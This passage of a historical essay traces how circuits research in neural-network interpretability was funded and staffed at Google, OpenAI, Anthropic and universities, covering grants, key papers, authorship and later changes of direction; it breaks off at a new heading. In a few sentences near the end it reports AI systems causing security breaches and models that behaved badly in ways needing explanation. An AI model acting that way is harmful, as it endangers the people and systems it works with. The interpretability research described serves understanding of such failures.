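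One of the largest donations to OpenAI came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose executive director, Holden Karnofsky, had previously met Olah. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) records a grant of $30 million over three years, made in March 2017. *OpenAI — General Support* from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gives the same amount and date.

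OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered a grant that OpenAI could spend as it liked, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He planned to argue for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and for good basic research. Circuits research fits that description, but there is no sign that the grant led OpenAI to hire Olah. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

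Benjamin Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that the grant was too small to matter much to OpenAI financially, and that OpenAI mainly gained recognition as a safety organisation. The first claim is doubtful, because OpenAI received $33.2 million in contributions in 2017, according to its tax filings, and $10 million a year was 30 per cent of that. The second is more plausible, because Open Philanthropy itself expected more from the partnership than from the money, and one of its aims was to make safety research more respectable.

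In March 2019, OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Olah's pay for that year reflects the change, with about two-thirds coming from the nonprofit and one-third from related organisations. Contributions to the nonprofit then fell from $33.6 million in 2019 to $2.7 million in 2020 and $3,066 in 2021. Investors therefore probably paid for most of the Circuits thread, which began in March 2020. Early investors included both a venture capital firm, Khosla Ventures, and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn.

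Anthropic was a company from the beginning. On 28 May 2021 it announced that it had raised $124 million in its first round, led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The other named investors were James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (later Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum). Olah said that Tallinn cared a lot about AI safety and that the others were mostly individuals rather than venture capital firms. He also said that Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that may put a stated mission ahead of its shareholders' profits.

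Some people had therefore supported both labs, OpenAI with donations and Anthropic with investments. Tallinn was among the new donors that OpenAI (2018) announced in February 2018, three years before he invested in Anthropic. Moskovitz's foundation had supported the OpenAI grant, and he then bought shares in Anthropic. Unlike the donations, the investments might make them a large profit. But if they wanted to make AI safer in both cases, it is hard to call the donations philanthropic and the investments purely corporate.

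The donors and investors gave money to a whole organisation rather than to circuits research specifically, and the organisation's managers decided to spend some of the money on Olah's team.

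## Could universities, grants or volunteers have carried the work?

Researchers outside the three companies also studied the insides of neural networks between 2017 and 2021. The groups described here developed careful tests of what the parts of a network do, published the results at conferences and found funders for the work. None of them tried to go through a whole network neuron by neuron and read its weights.

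### Scoring neurons at MIT

In June 2020, Olah told a conference that machine learning had no tradition of evaluating claims about what a neuron detects. Three years earlier, five researchers at MIT had proposed one way to do it in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). They checked each neuron against a large set of pictures in which people had marked where things were. The set covered 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects, parts of objects and scenes.

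A neuron in an image network produces an output at many positions in a picture. For each neuron, the researchers found the level that its output exceeded at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the whole set. They marked the regions above that level and measured how well these matched the regions that people had labelled with a given concept:

score = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one of them

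Suppose a neuron's strongest responses cover 10,000 pixels, lamps cover 8,000, and the two overlap on 3,000. Together they cover 10,000 + 8,000 − 3,000 = 15,000 pixels, so the score is 3,000 / 15,000 = 0.2. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if its best score was above 0.04. This is a low threshold, because two regions of the same size need to share only about 8 per cent of their pixels to meet it. They found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked against one another.

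They also asked people online to judge the labels for AlexNet, an older image network. For the fifth-layer neurons that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent.

The most important result for circuits research concerned whether single neurons were worth studying. An earlier study had found random combinations of neurons just as meaningful as single ones, which would make single neurons an arbitrary choice of what to study. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons in a layer of AlexNet with 256 random mixtures of them, then undid the mixing before the next layer so that the network's answers stayed exactly the same. The number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80 per cent.

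Training had therefore aligned many features with single neurons. A well-chosen combination of neurons could still be easier to interpret than a polysemantic neuron, so single neurons may not be the best units. But the experiment was a good reason to start with them, as the Clarity team later did.

Automatic scoring allowed the MIT group to compare 24 networks, including some with the same design as InceptionV1, a comparison the Clarity team could not have made by hand. They found that batch normalization, a common way to speed up training, greatly reduced the number of detectors, although the network's accuracy rose slightly.

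However, the method could find only concepts on the list. It labelled one neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". It would probably have given the Clarity team's high-low frequency detectors a wrong label or none, because the team had not expected them. The scores also did not show how the weights produce a neuron's response.

### Swapping values inside language models

In 2020, two groups changed the internal workings of a language model to see whether its answer would change. One group's paper, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), studied gender bias in GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had made public. Most of the group were at Harvard or at two Israeli universities, and Jesse Vig worked on the study at the Palo Alto Research Center, a company laboratory.

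When the model read "The nurse said that", it gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" instead of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 13.1. The researchers measured the effect of changing the word as:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

To find out which neurons carried the effect, the researchers recorded a neuron's output on the "man" sentence, then ran the model on the "nurse" sentence with that neuron set to the recorded value. If "he" became more likely relative to "she", some of the effect passed through that neuron. Medical researchers face a similar problem when a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, because the aspirin may also affect the illness.

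In a small version of GPT-2, changing 4 per cent of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. In a similar test with pronouns, changing 10 of the model's 144 attention heads was enough to match the effect of changing all the heads. When Vig and colleagues changed each neuron separately, the effects added up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3.

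The Clarity team ran a similar experiment when it removed a dog-head detector, but Vig and colleagues published much fuller measurements. However, they identified the parts that mattered without determining from the weights how those parts worked.

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) came closer to describing a circuit. Two of the researchers were at Stanford and one was at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. They asked whether BERT, a public language model from Google, followed a particular procedure when it judged whether one sentence implied another. For example, "the children are holding flowers" implies "the children are holding plants". Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the implication, so "the children are not holding plants" implies "the children are not holding flowers". One procedure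 that always works is to compare the two words that differ, here "flowers" and "plants", and then reverse the result if there is a "not".

After training on ordinary examples, BERT was right 94 per cent of the time without "not" and 2 per cent with it. After further training on sentences with "not", it scored 90 per cent on new ones whose key words it had not seen in such sentences during that training. The researchers then looked for a place inside BERT that stored the comparison between the two words. While BERT was judging one pair of sentences, they replaced the numbers at one place with those it had calculated there for another pair. If that place stored the comparison, the answer should flip when the two pairs had opposite comparisons and stay the same otherwise.

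They tried this for every ordered pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7.2 million swaps. They found four groups, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, in which every swap gave the predicted answer. If the swaps had affected the answers at random, even one group larger than 20 would have been extremely unlikely. But the four groups cover at most 245 examples, or 9 per cent, so the researchers claimed only that BERT partly followed the procedure.

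Geiger and colleagues had 36 candidate places but only enough computing power to test one thoroughly. Testing all 36 would have taken about 258 million swaps. More computers would have helped, even though anyone could download the model.

Both groups chose a behaviour first and looked for the parts responsible, while the Clarity team started from the weights and tried to work out what they computed. This took the team much more work per neuron, but gave it a better chance of finding something nobody had thought to look for.

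### The dispute with language researchers

The experiments on GPT-2 and BERT came from an established research community. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that BlackboxNLP, a workshop for researchers who analyse language networks, first met in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at computational linguistics conferences. Many of these researchers had struggled to find an audience before then. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics gave interpretability its own track at its main conference.

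The community's standard techniques included probing, in which researchers train a small second program to read a fact, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal numbers. But a network may contain information that it never uses, and some probes seemed to extract more from random numbers than from a trained network. The causal experiments of 2020 were partly a response to this problem.

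When people inspired by circuits research began studying language models, some language researchers complained that the newcomers were repeating known results. In 2023 Jacob Andreas joked on Twitter that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Activation patching is the general name for swaps like those described above. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, one of the main contributors to Anthropic's first circuits paper, credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to the Vig and Geiger papers of 2020.

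The complaint is fair in cases like this one, but less so for the circuits program. Most of the remarks that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote date from 2023 or later and are about a much larger movement, which published mainly on blogs and forums that language researchers did not read. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the circuits approach "crucial and novel within computer vision", where most interpretability researchers were making saliency maps.

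Olah also had a different aim. In slides from June 2020, he asked whether people could reverse engineer a network, and added that this "generally isn't what interpretability research aims to do". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, report that supporters of the mechanistic approach later defended it by arguing that detailed mechanisms gave deeper insight into a model's behaviour. This argument is convincing for the curve detectors, which the Clarity team understood well enough to rebuild by hand, but less so for later studies that only located a behaviour in a language model, because language researchers were already doing that.

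The two communities have since moved closer together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists David Bau and Atticus Geiger as authors alongside staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At BlackboxNLP in November 2025, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues presented *circuit-tracer*, software for finding circuits. One of the four worked at the University of Amsterdam and the other three at Anthropic.

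By 2020, universities had researchers who could run causal experiments on neural networks, and a respected conference where they could publish the results. They did not need jobs at AI companies to do this work, but they needed the companies to release models like GPT-2 and BERT.

### The Slack group

The Clarity team also tried to recruit volunteers through the opening page of Distill's Circuits thread. The team invited outsiders to write short articles and offered small projects to people who wanted to help but did not know where to start. Volunteers could discuss their work with the team in a public channel on Slack, a messaging service.

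Olah reported that by June 2020 the channel had more than 300 members. About 20 of them were active, and about 10 researchers from several institutions were working on circuits projects. He also mentioned several unpublished drafts. It is unclear whether these researchers included members of his own team.

Few of these projects seem to have been published in the thread. Its author list is supposed to include every participant, and it names only two people from outside OpenAI, Ben Egan of Mount Royal University and Swee Kiat Lim of Stanford. They wrote a notebook for *Visualizing Weights* that let readers use its methods in PyTorch, a popular programming library. Olah's original notebook used a different library. Other members of the channel, including Humza Iqbal and Vincent Tjeng, commented on drafts.

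The volunteers' help was useful, but they depended on the team for methods and advice, and there is little sign that they could have led the research. The catalogue of InceptionV1 also did not visibly grow without the team. In October 2021 Olah estimated that about 30 per cent of the network's neurons were understood, the same share as in June 2020. He may have reused the old estimate, but if volunteers had finished a large part of the network, he would probably have said so.

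The volunteers' limited output does not prove that outsiders were incapable of the work. The team had salaries and could spend months on one family of neurons, while an unpaid student had to fit a project around a degree. A few funded positions might have produced more than the 300 free memberships did.

### Which grants existed by 2021?

Several funders were already paying for research on the internals of neural networks, usually as part of a broader program. The table lists the funding for the projects in this section.

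| Research | Who paid |
|---|---|
| *Network Dissection* (2017) | US National Science Foundation; US Navy research office, through a faculty fellowship; MIT; Toyota; Google and Amazon; Facebook, through a fellowship; Nvidia, which gave hardware |
| A longer follow-up by the MIT group | The same funders, plus the US defence research agency DARPA |
| Vig and colleagues' study of GPT-2 (2020) | A Siebel Fellowship for one author and a Harvard research initiative for another |
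| Charles River Analytics' work on explaining AI decisions | DARPA, close to $8 million over four years |
| Projects at six universities, chosen in 2022 | Open Philanthropy |

Google's money therefore supported the study of neurons at MIT as well as at Google Brain.

DARPA's Explainable AI program, which began in May 2017, was the nearest thing to a large public fund for this kind of work. It supported 11 teams of developers for four years, plus a team that studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that it was meant for people who rely on an AI system's decisions, such as an intelligence analyst judging whether a warning is worth following up. The teams had to test whether their explanations helped these users perform better, predict the system's behaviour and trust it when they should.

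A study of curve detectors would have done badly in a test like that. DARPA also wanted to buy specific work. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), offered contracts and cooperative agreements and ruled out grants. But the rules left room for some basic research. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the MIT group's follow-up, also studied what single neurons respond to, and it lists the DARPA program first among its funders.

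The amounts were also large enough to fund this kind of work. Charles River Analytics, a company whose team included Brown University and the University of Massachusetts, received about $2 million a year, close to the estimated $2.1 million a year for the Clarity team, though Charles River had to share the money among four organisations.

No funder seems to have called for proposals specifically about reverse engineering networks until October 2021. Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, then asked for proposals on making AI systems do what their designers intend. Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published the part on interpretability, *Interpretability*, which Olah had written while at Anthropic.

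Olah asked for research that turned a network's weights into algorithms a person could understand. He preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a network to a looser account of the whole. He also wanted methods that could find algorithms nobody had anticipated. This last condition would have been difficult for Network Dissection to meet, because it used a fixed list of concepts, and for Geiger and colleagues, who chose a procedure first and then looked for it in the network.

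Beckstead and Bergal wrote that anyone, including people without a university post, could apply to Open Philanthropy for up to $1 million over at most two years. Recipients had to send a three-page report every six months. Open Philanthropy would not renew the grants, but it might invite people who had done outstanding work to apply for larger and longer ones.

Applications closed on 10 January 2022, about three weeks after Anthropic published its first circuits paper. In April, Open Philanthropy recommended $16.6 million for projects across all the areas it had advertised, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). The six recipients listed under interpretability all worked at universities. They included David Bau, by then at Northeastern University, and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, who had worked on the GPT-2 study. Academics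 were willing to take this money, and some had been doing related work for years, but the grants came too late to pay for any of the circuits program.

### Could an academic have spent years on one network?

There is good evidence that the Clarity team's way of working did not suit the usual academic paper. Distill called a single circuit "a small and unusual topic for a paper" and set up the thread partly to make room for such articles. Hubinger had similarly argued that conferences rewarded record scores on shared benchmarks. The MIT group examined 24 networks in one paper and produced a score that other researchers could use on their own, whereas the Clarity team spent most of three years on one network and produced no such score.

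There is also evidence that universities were more flexible than this suggests. Bau went from scoring neurons in 2017 to a professorship and an Open Philanthropy grant for interpretability in 2022. The conference track introduced in 2020 gave language researchers a regular place to publish similar work. University biologists can spend a whole career on one species of worm, so academia does not rule out long studies of a single object. But those biologists already have journals that publish such work and colleagues who accept that the worm is worth studying.

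We do not know whether a university would have supported the study of InceptionV1, because we know of no such proposal that was accepted or refused. A tenured professor could probably have started the project without asking permission, since the network was public and the computing was cheap. The difficulty would have been finding engineers to join and students willing to risk their careers on it.

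A grant on Open Philanthropy's terms could have reduced that risk. The maximum of $500,000 a year is about a quarter of the estimate for the Clarity team, but students and junior researchers cost much less than OpenAI's staff. If each person cost $100,000 a year, which is only a guess, the grant would have paid for a team of five. After two years, the team would have needed new funding. That is roughly the time between Olah's first attempts to read weights in 2018 and the publication of *Zoom In*.

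Probably no one would have offered a grant for circuits research in 2017. When Olah argued for funding in 2021, his main evidence that people could reverse engineer part of a modern network was the Circuits thread, and he used the curve circuits to explain what full understanding would mean. A university applicant in 2017 would have had none of those results to cite.

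## How much depended on a few people?

Counting who wrote the circuits program's publications is one way to measure how much it depended on a few people. The count includes every research article Olah co-wrote about the inside of neural networks, from *Feature Visualization* in November 2017 to Anthropic's first circuits paper in December 2021. It excludes announcements, software and exercises.

ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists 21 publications on its page *Olah, Chris*. Fifteen remain after excluding the four published before *Feature Visualization*, one on the theory of reinforcement learning, and the opening page of the Circuits thread. The Anthropic paper, which is not in the index, brings the total to sixteen. Olah groups his work in much the same way on his own website, colah, where he lists the reinforcement learning article under "Miscellaneous".

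*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* is the Clarity team's catalogue of the network's first five layers. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* is about different ways of representing an image during feature visualization, and *Understanding RL Vision* is about a network that learned to play a video game. The last column of the table shows how many of five people (Olah, Schubert, Carter, Cammarata and Goh) were authors of each paper.

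| Publication | Authors, in order | Main employer | Of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* (2017) | Olah, Mordvintsev, Schubert | Google | 2 |
| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) | Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson, Carter, Schubert, Ye, Mordvintsev | Google | 3 |
| *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) | Mordvintsev, Pezzotti, Schubert, Olah | Google | 2 |
| *Activation Atlas* (2019) | Carter, Armstrong, Schubert, Johnson, Olah | Google and OpenAI | 3 |
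| *Zoom In* (2020) | Olah, Cammarata, Schubert, Goh, Petrov, Carter | OpenAI | 5 |
| *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020) | Olah, Cammarata, Schubert, Goh, Petrov, Carter | OpenAI | 5 |
| *Curve Detectors* (2020) | Cammarata, Goh, Carter, Schubert, Petrov, Olah | OpenAI | 5 |
| *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) | Hilton, Cammarata, Carter, Goh, Olah | OpenAI | 4 |
| *Naturally Occurring Equivariance* (2020) | Olah, Cammarata, Voss, Schubert, Goh | OpenAI | 4 |
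| *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) | Schubert, Voss, Cammarata, Goh, Olah | OpenAI | 4 |
| *Curve Circuits* (2021) | Cammarata, Goh, Carter, Voss, Schubert, Olah | OpenAI | 5 |
| *Visualizing Weights* (2021) | Voss, Cammarata, Goh, Petrov, Schubert, Egan, Lim, Olah | OpenAI | 4 |
| *Multimodal Neurons* (2021) | Goh, Cammarata, Voss, Carter, Petrov, Schubert, Radford, Olah | OpenAI | 5 |
| *Branch Specialization* (2021) | Voss, Goh, Cammarata, Petrov, Schubert, Olah | OpenAI | 4 |
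| *Weight Banding* (2021) | Petrov, Voss, Schubert, Cammarata, Goh, Olah | OpenAI | 4 |
| *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) | Elhage, Nanda, Olsson, 21 others, Olah | Anthropic | 1 |

Olah is an author of all sixteen publications, Schubert of fourteen, Cammarata and Goh of eleven each, and Carter of eight. Olah is on every one because the list started from his own publications.

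The Circuits thread is a fairer test because outsiders could propose articles for it. Olah, Schubert, Cammarata and Goh each signed all nine of its research articles, making up 36 of the 54 names in the bylines, counting repeats. Earlier authors decided which articles to accept, but there is no sign that they turned anyone down.

### What a byline hides

People who lead a project and people who maintain its software get the same credit in a byline. In their study of CLIP's neurons, Goh and colleagues take a long paragraph to list Goh's contributions, from planning the research to building new tools for searching the model. Schubert's entry reads "Helped with general infrastructure." His fourteen articles may partly reflect how many projects used his software, though he also made discoveries. Petrov and colleagues credit him with finding weight banding by accident, when he mistook its stripes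 for a bug.

The order of names is also a poor guide to who did the work. Olah is first on five of the sixteen papers and last on the other eleven. In many sciences the last place goes to the senior researcher, who may have done anything from designing the project to paying for it. Olah drafted the Anthropic paper and led the work, although his name comes twenty-fifth. He also made the first observation behind *Branch Specialization*, where he is last of six. On *Weight Banding*, where he is also last of six, he is credited only with informing the research and helping with the editing.

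The CLIP study, which Goh led, is the best evidence that people other than Olah could run a project. Goh and Petrov spotted the Spider-Man neuron, and Cammarata made the connection to neuroscience and labelled more than 1,500 images. Alec Radford, who was not on the Clarity team, suggested fooling CLIP with written words. But Olah wrote the section on neurons for regions of the world and, according to the study's list of contributions, "actively mentored each member of the team". We can't tell how the study would have turned out without him. What his employers did after he left is more useful evidence of how much depended on him.

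### Google after 2018

Some of the original group stayed at Google, but there is no sign that any of them continued the research there by studying networks' weights. *Activation Atlas* had five authors, three of whom still worked at Google when it came out in March 2019, but one of them, Carter, had joined OpenAI a year later. Mordvintsev, who had started this line of research with DeepDream, was working on a different subject by 2020. ML Anthology's *Distill 2020* lists him as first author of an article on neural cellular automata, which are grids of identical cells that each update themselves based on their neighbours.

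Google continued other kinds of interpretability research. In 2023 it merged Google Brain with DeepMind, its other AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. That June, *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) questioned how reliable feature visualizations were. Geirhos worked at Google DeepMind, so Google now employed a researcher who was helping to test the weaknesses of a method it had paid for.

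Been Kim, who also co-wrote the paper, leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. She and Lisa Schut led a study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, that came close to what Olah had called microscope AI. The researchers found positions that AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters could not, then designed a course to teach the grandmasters the idea behind AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters felt they had learned something. Neel Nanda, who described the study to 80,000 Hours, knew of no other case of people extracting superhuman knowledge from a network this way. He also said that Kim's work was very different from most mechanistic interpretability.

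### How Neel Nanda came to lead a team at DeepMind

Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, came to the subject through Olah. He told 80,000 Hours that he had always heard neural networks were black boxes, and found this "extremely depressing" until he came across Olah's work on image models. Olah later became his boss at Anthropic, where they worked together on the first circuits paper.

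It is unclear when the DeepMind team began, or whether Nanda founded it or took over an existing group. It was at work by November 2024, when researchers presented Gemma Scope at BlackboxNLP, the language researchers' workshop. Gemma Scope is a large set of sparse autoencoders for Google's public Gemma 2 models. Barez and colleagues list ten authors for it, with Nanda last. None of the other nine had co-written any of the sixteen publications in the count.

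Nanda also showed that he could read an unfamiliar algorithm from the weights. He studied a small model trained on modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. A person might add the numbers and subtract 12, but there is also a geometrical method. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150 degrees. Turning through both gives 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. A network can do this by multiplying and adding waves:

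cos(270° + 150°) = cos 270° × cos 150° − sin 270° × sin 150° = 0.5 = cos 60°

Nanda found that the model had learned an algorithm of this kind, which nobody had programmed into it. He has also spent a lot of time teaching others. *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* introduces a three-hour recording in which he reads through the Anthropic paper, explains the hard parts and gives his opinion on which results have held up.

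Google eventually employed Nanda, who had trained with Olah, but by the time of his 80,000 Hours interview he was no longer trying to finish Olah's project. He originally thought that researchers might come to understand everything important inside a model, but he said in the interview that "the ambitious vision just hasn't worked out very well". He now expects interpretability to be moderately useful and has become enthusiastic about probes, which language researchers were already using in 2016.

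### OpenAI without Olah

OpenAI is a better test of what the others could do without him, because four of the thread's authors were still there after he left. Their last articles appeared in April 2021, and there is no sign of another circuits article from OpenAI for about two years after that.

At least two of the four had other work. ML Anthology's *Goh, Gabriel* shows that Goh co-wrote the 2021 papers on CLIP itself and on a system for generating pictures from text, and that Voss worked on the second. OpenAI had good reason to want them on those projects, but they could not also trace circuits full-time.

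Interpretability research returned to OpenAI in 2023 under Cammarata, a former member of Olah's team. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he writes that he started the company's project on automated interpretability, in which one language model wrote explanations of the neurons in another. This was a sensible response to the complaint that the Clarity team's method took too much labour. The results were discouraging, since even by the project's most generous measure only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable.

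In 2024, OpenAI's researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's outputs into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which can be nonzero at once, and learns to rebuild the outputs from that list. Researchers hope each entry will correspond to one feature. Leo Gao was first author of OpenAI's main paper on the method and Goh was fourth of nine, so the Clarity team took part but apparently did not lead the work.

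By late 2025, OpenAI was publishing circuits research without any of the Clarity team. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, had six authors, none of whom had been on that team. They tried to make their models easier to understand before studying them. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others.

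The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues gave them 20 simple tasks and, for each one, used a program to delete as much of the network as possible while keeping it good at the task. The program replaced each deleted part's output with its average value. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers deleted only the circuit, the model did badly, which is good evidence that they had found the right parts.

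One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has twelve parts and nine connections. An early layer produces two numbers at the opening mark. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues had described the same division between where a head attends and what it copies.

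Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects the opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far:

signal = number of opening brackets ÷ number of tokens

With two opening brackets, the signal would be 2/10 = 0.2 after ten tokens but only 2/40 = 0.05 after forty. (These numbers are invented.) If the model needs a signal of 0.1 to detect a nested list, it should leave out the second closing bracket when the list is long. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model made this mistake.

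Each of the three circuits that OpenAI's researchers interpreted by hand took about one day of a researcher's time, compared with months for the curve detectors. But the researchers had chosen circuits that looked simple, in models designed to be easy to interpret. Such models are very inefficient to train, and the researchers thought they would probably never match the best ordinary models. OpenAI called the approach "a very ambitious bet" in its announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*. Olah had described his own belief in similar terms in 2021.

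The new leaders had some ties to the Clarity team. Dan Mossing leads OpenAI's mechanistic interpretability team, according to an MIT Technology Review report quoted on a personal blog (mishka_discord, 2025). He had worked on the 2023 project that Cammarata started, and Gao had worked with Goh on sparse autoencoders. Dupre la Tour had also collaborated with Goh. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for the internal causes of bad behaviour in language models, a more immediate concern than how a network detects curves.

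Cammarata has since moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company that Anthropic has backed. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. During the talks, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. The purchase would have given OpenAI access again to the expertise of a former employee, but Goodfire also has products and many other employees, so the price of $5 billion or more doesn't measure what one researcher is worth.

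### One car circuit, found by two people

*Zoom In* relied on a single example to illustrate superposition, the car feature spread over dog neurons. In recent work, Cammarata writes that he and Olah found it in 2019 and that he never saw another of its kind. As far as he knows, nobody has published one.

He now thinks they misread it. If the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons, some later neuron should have recovered it from that combination, and he reports that none did. He argues that faults in the network's design caused most of the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's last layers, and that weak tools made the problem look worse. To test this, he retrained the network with newer design features, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were understandable in the original, but 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret in the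 new version.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated features when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have been full of such mixtures. Instead, he found that their neurons represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a recent Chinese language model, he estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons had one main function, counting their positive and negative outputs separately. He and four colleagues at Goodfire followed this up in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which again concluded that neurons were suitable units for study.

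Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what he counts as one job. There is also other evidence for superposition, which researchers at Anthropic later demonstrated in small artificial networks. But he may well be right about the car circuit. If he is, a mistake by two people in 2019 helped persuade much of the field that it could not study neurons directly, and the mistake was found only when one of them rechecked the work.

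### One person, a group or an idea?

Circuits research depended largely, but not entirely, on Olah. It began at each company when he arrived, although Google supported the earlier work on neurons rather than the reading of weights. It ended at Google when he left, and his departure from OpenAI was followed by a gap there, even though four of his colleagues stayed. But Gao and colleagues found and tested circuits without him, and Nanda worked out the clock algorithm without him.

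If a small group trained its successors, we would expect the work to be interrupted after Olah left and then to recover under people who had worked with him or his team. This describes OpenAI and Google DeepMind fairly well. It also fits Anthropic, where the team has changed a great deal. *Circuit Tracing*, a major Anthropic paper from 2025, has 27 authors, as listed in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Only Olah and Carter had belonged to the earlier group at Google and OpenAI. Henighan, Andy Jones and Tom Conerly had worked with Olah on the 2021 paper, but its three core contributors, Elhage, Nanda and Olsson, were not on the new one.

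Anthropic's team could therefore replace almost everyone. But Olah was still an author, so its success isn't evidence that the group could have replaced him. The links at OpenAI are also weaker evidence than they look. Mossing may have learned a lot from Cammarata, or they may have shared a paper just because OpenAI had few interpretability researchers.

The remaining possibility is that other people would soon have had the same idea, but for image networks nobody else seems to have been close to it. If they had been, somebody with no connection to the group should have been turning weights into algorithms before *Zoom In* appeared in March 2020, because anyone who tried it later could have got the idea from the article. InceptionV1 had been public for years by then, and the Clarity team knew of nobody who had done this for a network's hidden layers. The MIT group had studied thousands of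 neurons without taking this step.

Research on language models may have depended less on a few people. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that by 2019 researchers had connected single neurons to sentiment and grammar, and had found attention heads that tracked sentence structure. Researchers had also intervened in models to check that some of these heads affected the output. Olah's discovery of induction heads required asking how two heads worked together, which was a smaller step. Another group might well have taken it within a few years, even without knowing about curve detectors.

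The before-and-after comparison also has a weakness, because Olah's arrival or departure was rarely the only change. Schubert and Carter followed him from Google to OpenAI, so Google lost three of the five most frequent authors within about two years. Google's experience therefore shows what happens when most of a group leaves, but perhaps very little about how much the work depended on Olah himself.

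OpenAI kept more of the group, but its priorities were changing. It had taken Microsoft's investment in 2019 and was building much larger models. Researchers across the field were also moving from images to language, so InceptionV1 would probably have lost its appeal even if Olah had stayed. The team also lost its usual place to publish new projects when Distill went on hiatus in July 2021.

Anthropic has changed direction too. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had historically aimed mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He gave two reasons, neither related to who was on the team: models were doing more of their thinking without writing it down, and some had behaved badly in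 ways the company needed to explain.

With only three employers to compare, we cannot separate the effect of losing Olah from the effects of losing his colleagues and changing goals. The program most likely depended heavily on him until about 2020, while there was little published work to learn the method from. By 2025, enough people had learned it for OpenAI to do circuits research without any of the original team.

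## What did dependence on employers cost the research?

A company that pays for research can also redirect it. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse engineer whole networks, and Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Between the two announcements, Cammarata publicly withdrew his and Olah's interpretation of the car circuit. Researchers at universities also change their minds and make mistakes, so dependence on companies harmed the research only where a different employer would have avoided the problem.

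### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

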